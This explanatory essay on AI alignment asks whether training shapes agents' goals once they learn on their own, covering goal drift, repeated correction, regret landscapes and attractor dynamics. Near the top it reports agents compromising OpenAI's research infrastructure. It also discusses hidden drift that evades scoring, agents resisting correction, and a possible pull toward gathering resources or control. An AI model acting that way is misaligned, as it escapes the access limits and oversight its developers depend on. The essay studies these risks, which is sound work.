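Goals depend more on who chooses the direction of the research than on who writes the code. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. By its own account, Anthropic has delegated more. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, while Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach. Anthropic also said that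 AI had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, where it designs its successor without human help.

A company can also lose some control over training without delegating it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it added restrictions. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with any model's training, but agents with access to that infrastructure might be able to.

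## Can the loss-landscape reading be extended to gains made outside training?

An agent can save a lesson, write a tool or reason its way to a new conclusion without its weights moving in the loss landscape. Someone who favours the loss-landscape reading could still argue that because training built the agent, it may also set the direction of whatever the agent learns later. Developers could also train agents on the long tasks in which this learning happens, or keep updating them after release to correct any drift in their goals.

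### What a learner inherits from training

Training clearly leaves an agent with habits and concepts that affect how it learns later. Murfet's account is the best reason to hope that its goals do too. If deep patterns persist when the data changes and shallow ones don't, developers could try to embed the intended goals as deeply as reasoning and planning.

The new measures of robustness that Murfet called for on AXRP could help with changes that developers can describe beforehand. If developers know that people will use a model in a new language, they can check which structures survive the switch. But when an agent changes its own situation by inventing things, developers would have to know what it will invent before they could run a similar check.

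Experience after training can also override trained habits. Han and colleagues describe training as giving an agent a strong expectation in favour of following the rules, and each rewarded violation as evidence against it. If each rewarded violation halves the odds of keeping a trained habit, then raising the starting odds from 1,000 to 1 to a million to 1 moves the switch from about 10 violations to about 20. Stronger training therefore only delays the switch, unless the agent also meets cases that reward the habit.

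The results for GPT-4.1-mini are more encouraging. Its tool use fell only from 58.6% to 47.1% over five rounds of easy problems, a much smaller drop than in the models trained for the study. It could tell easy problems from hard ones and mostly used the tool on the hard ones. Perhaps a habit lasts longer if the model has also learned when it applies, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show it.

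An agent can also retain a useful disposition but fail to apply it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave them 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for their own use. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples. When the prompt told that model to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. All the samples were malicious, so we can't tell how many harmless projects the more cautious agents would have refused. Still, the models could evidently recognise much of the danger, but they needed someone to foresee the situation and remind them to check for it.

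Inheritance therefore explains where an agent starts and which lessons it is likely to draw first, but not where it will be after many rounds of its own inventions, because each round changes the conditions for the next.

### Training on the whole task

Reinforcement learning can bring some of this later learning back under training. A model might spend hours on a problem, reasoning, taking notes and trying several methods, before it receives a score. The gradient update then strengthens the choices that led to a good score, including choices about what to write down and how to use it. The weights don't change during the task, but training shapes how the model learns while they are fixed.

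Besides the agent's influence on its own training data, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention other difficulties with reinforcement learning, including representations that are harder for people to interpret and sudden jumps to superhuman performance. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* deals with the data problem by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own:

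G(w) = R_max − R(w)

The theory can use episodes that earlier versions of the agent recorded, by weighting them differently in the average reward. If the current agent is twice as likely as the earlier one to take the actions in an episode, that episode counts double. The free-energy formula then works with regret in place of loss under certain conditions, which hold, for example, when actions have no random effects. It predicts that agents will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

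The researchers tested this with another mouse looking for cheese, on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was on a random square. The mouse earned 1 point for reaching the cheese, reduced by 2% for every extra step. The researchers estimated the local learning coefficient in 25 separately trained networks, whose behaviour went through distinct stages:

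| Stage | What the mouse does | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, by way of the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

In the training run the paper shows in detail, regret fell sharply and the coefficient rose at each change of stage, as the theory predicts.

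The second stage matters most for alignment. When some episodes put the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that wants cheese earns more reward than one that wants corners. Yet these networks kept heading for the corner for a long time, even though most episodes had the cheese in a random place. If training had stopped then, the mouse would have had the wrong goal even though the reward favoured the right one.

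The stages also depended on how fast the reward shrank. At 3% a step, a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 26%, and at 1% it reduces it by about 10%. The best policy is the same either way, but the networks took longer to reach the second stage, corner-seeking, when the reward shrank more slowly. In some of those settings they skipped that stage and went directly from random movement to the cheese. Developers who planned to notice corner-seeking and correct it might therefore have no opportunity to do so.

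This extends the loss-landscape reading to agents that act, at least in a world of 14,520 situations where researchers can calculate the regret exactly. The paper also suggests that the same preference for simplicity could favour an agent that gathers resources or control, because one habit that helps in many environments may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each. Training on more tasks could then strengthen a tendency Soares fears.

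Training episodes also have to end. If each one lasts a day and an agent later keeps its notes for a year, the regret doesn't measure how those notes affect the agent on day 200. Developers can lengthen the episodes, but a year-long episode takes a year to produce one score. Two goals that earn the same reward in every episode also have the same regret, however long the episodes are.

### Correcting goals again and again

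Developers could accept that an agent's goals will drift between updates and rely on later updates to bring them back. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what this requires. Let the agent's goals drift by an amount d between updates, and let each update remove a fraction r of the total drift. If the drift is e after one update, then after the next it is

new e = (1 − r)(e + d)

The drift stops growing when the new value equals the old one, which happens at

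e = d(1 − r)/r

With r at one half, the drift after each update goes like this:

| Updates | Drift if d = 1 | Drift if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 10.0 |

If drift between updates is ten times larger, the remaining error is too. Stronger corrections can bring the error back down, but each update would have to remove about 91% of the drift instead of 50%. Even then, the drift would reach 11 just before each update, and the agent acts on its goals between updates. Updating ten times as often would help more because it would reduce d.

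The most important assumption is that the drift stays visible to the update, meaning that it affects the score. Suppose d is 1 and a tenth of each new drift doesn't affect the score. The visible part settles at 0.9, but the hidden part reaches 10 after 100 updates and keeps growing. Yudkowsky's asymmetry predicts this kind of hidden drift.

The model also assumes that existing drift doesn't cause more drift. If existing drift doubled between updates, halving it at each update would only cancel the doubling, and new drift would accumulate without limit. The model doesn't account for agents that resist correction or for harm that no later update can undo, and it doesn't fit sudden changes like the customer service agent's collapse.

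Experiments by Shao and colleagues, who added warnings to the prompts of agents that had become less safe, give a very rough estimate of r. Their warning about saved memories recovered 28% of a coding agent's lost refusals. It also cut unsafe choices by agents with misleading histories from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is also a 28% reduction. A similar instruction recovered 24% of the refusals lost through a new workflow. If each update removed a quarter of the drift, the drift would settle at three times d. But these were single instructions in a prompt, and repeating them probably wouldn't remove another quarter each time. Gradient updates could remove more of the drift than these instructions did, or less.

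A reader of Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argued that d will stay small. The reader cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times more computing power. On the reader's account, each model should therefore be only a little more capable than the last, and developers could fix what they found missing before the next one. The reader conceded that recursive self-improvement could change this.

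Byrnes replied that human abilities had grown enormously without such an upgrade from outside. In the drift model, slow progress in training limits how much one model differs from its predecessor, but not how much an agent learns between updates. Frequent updates would limit that learning, provided people could still judge what they were correcting.

People can usually do that now because they are involved in most of the work, where they see the new ideas and decide which to keep. Some hope that much more capable AIs will take over the supervision by doing alignment research themselves. Byrnes calls this a chicken-and-egg error. He thinks an AI that could replace human researchers could already learn without limit on its own, so people would need to have solved its alignment first.

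### Bowls, spirals and cycles

In the broadest sense, a process has a landscape if some quantity keeps falling until the process settles. Mathematicians call this quantity a Lyapunov function. It doesn't have to be a training loss, and the process doesn't have to take the steepest way down.

Consider three rules for moving a point on a map. The first halves its distance from the centre at each step. The second does the same but also makes a quarter turn. The third makes a quarter turn and moves the point halfway towards a circle of radius 8. Starting from (8, 0), they give:

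| Step | Bowl | Spiral | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 8) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−8, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −8) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (8, 0) |

The bowl is ordinary gradient descent. The spiral has a landscape too, because the distance from the centre falls at every step, although its constant turning means it isn't gradient descent on any function. On the cycle, the point returns to where it started, so no quantity that depends only on its position could fall all the way round, just as with the predators and prey. A point that starts away from the circle gets closer to it, so we can draw the circle as a valley floor, but the drawing doesn't show that the point keeps moving around the floor, or in which direction.

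Even ordinary training is not always gradient descent. Many reinforcement learning methods give distant rewards less weight than immediate ones. The correct gradient then also gives less weight to choices made later in an episode, but popular implementations omit this second discount. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

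In the paper's example, an agent makes two choices in a row and earns 1 point only if it gets both right. Suppose a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later, and training raises the chance of each right choice from 10% to 90%. Adding up the update's slopes along the way gives 0.792 if the first choice improves first and 0.728 if the second does. On any landscape, two routes between the same points have the same net change in height. These totals differ, so no landscape has these slopes.

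In another of their examples, the shortcut leads the agent towards a total reward of −99 when 99 was available. The update rule in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* leaves out the same factor, so the mice weren't descending the regret landscape exactly. This probably mattered little, because going straight to the cheese is the best policy from every square.

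Nota and Thomas also discuss temporal-difference learning, in which a system improves its forecast of future reward by comparing it with its next forecast. Its average update isn't generally a gradient either. But for some simple kinds of forecaster, mathematicians have proved that it settles at a single point and that the error of the forecasts there has an upper limit. So a method whose updates don't follow a gradient can still have some guarantees about where learning ends.

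### Attractors with fixed weights

Language models can approach an attractor without further training. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two similar groups of sentences, so each version resembled the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, the English results ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

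The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models. It also appeared in back-and-forth translation and repeated polishing. This is probably in part because a model can easily undo these tasks, since the original text is a reasonable paraphrase of its own paraphrase. The researchers also kept the most likely of ten candidates in each round, which left less room for the text to vary.

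Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, went further and tried to measure the landscape itself. They looked for detailed balance, a condition from physics in which, over the long run, a process makes each move as often as its reverse. Suppose an agent in state A moves to B 20% of the time, and in state B moves to A 10% of the time. Over the long run it will spend twice as long in B as in A, which we can represent by placing B lower on the landscape. If one set of heights fits the moves between every pair of states, the process has no net tendency to circulate.

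In one test, models received a word whose letters add up to 100, with A as 1 and Z as 26, and had to produce another word with the same total. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found five valid words and GPT-5 Nano found 645. Claude's lowest state was "ATTITUDE", while Gemini 2.5 Flash went back and forth between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". Gemini's switching is compatible with detailed balance, as is the alternation between paraphrases, because a process that switches between two states makes equal numbers of moves each way. Detailed balance rules out a steady circuit through three or more states.

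A larger test followed an agent that proposed formulas to fit some data. Across 50,228 recorded moves, the heights that Song and colleagues estimated predicted the relative rates of opposite moves with a correlation of 0.92. When they summarised the heights in a general equation, the agent showed a clear downhill trend, with about 70% of the common moves going downhill, 26% going uphill and the rest staying level. Lower formulas did not necessarily fit the data better, because the landscape described what the models tended to write next, which could differ from what anyone wanted them to find.

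The training loss was constant in these experiments because the weights were fixed. Something other than a training loss could therefore still govern an agent's goals. They might settle under the influence of the agent's feedback, its saved notes or its way of resolving conflicts, much as conversations between copies of a model settle on a few themes. The result would be easier to predict because it is an attractor, but it could be a good goal, a bad one or a repeating sequence of different goals.

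This kind of landscape is also much less useful for prediction than a training loss. Developers write down the loss before training starts, but Song and colleagues had to infer their heights from thousands of moves that agents had already made. Developers could do the same for goals by running an agent many times from different starting points and recording where it ends up. They would have to repeat the work if the agent changed its weights, because the chance of each move would also change. If the agent invented a new tool, it could reach states that appeared in none of the recorded runs.
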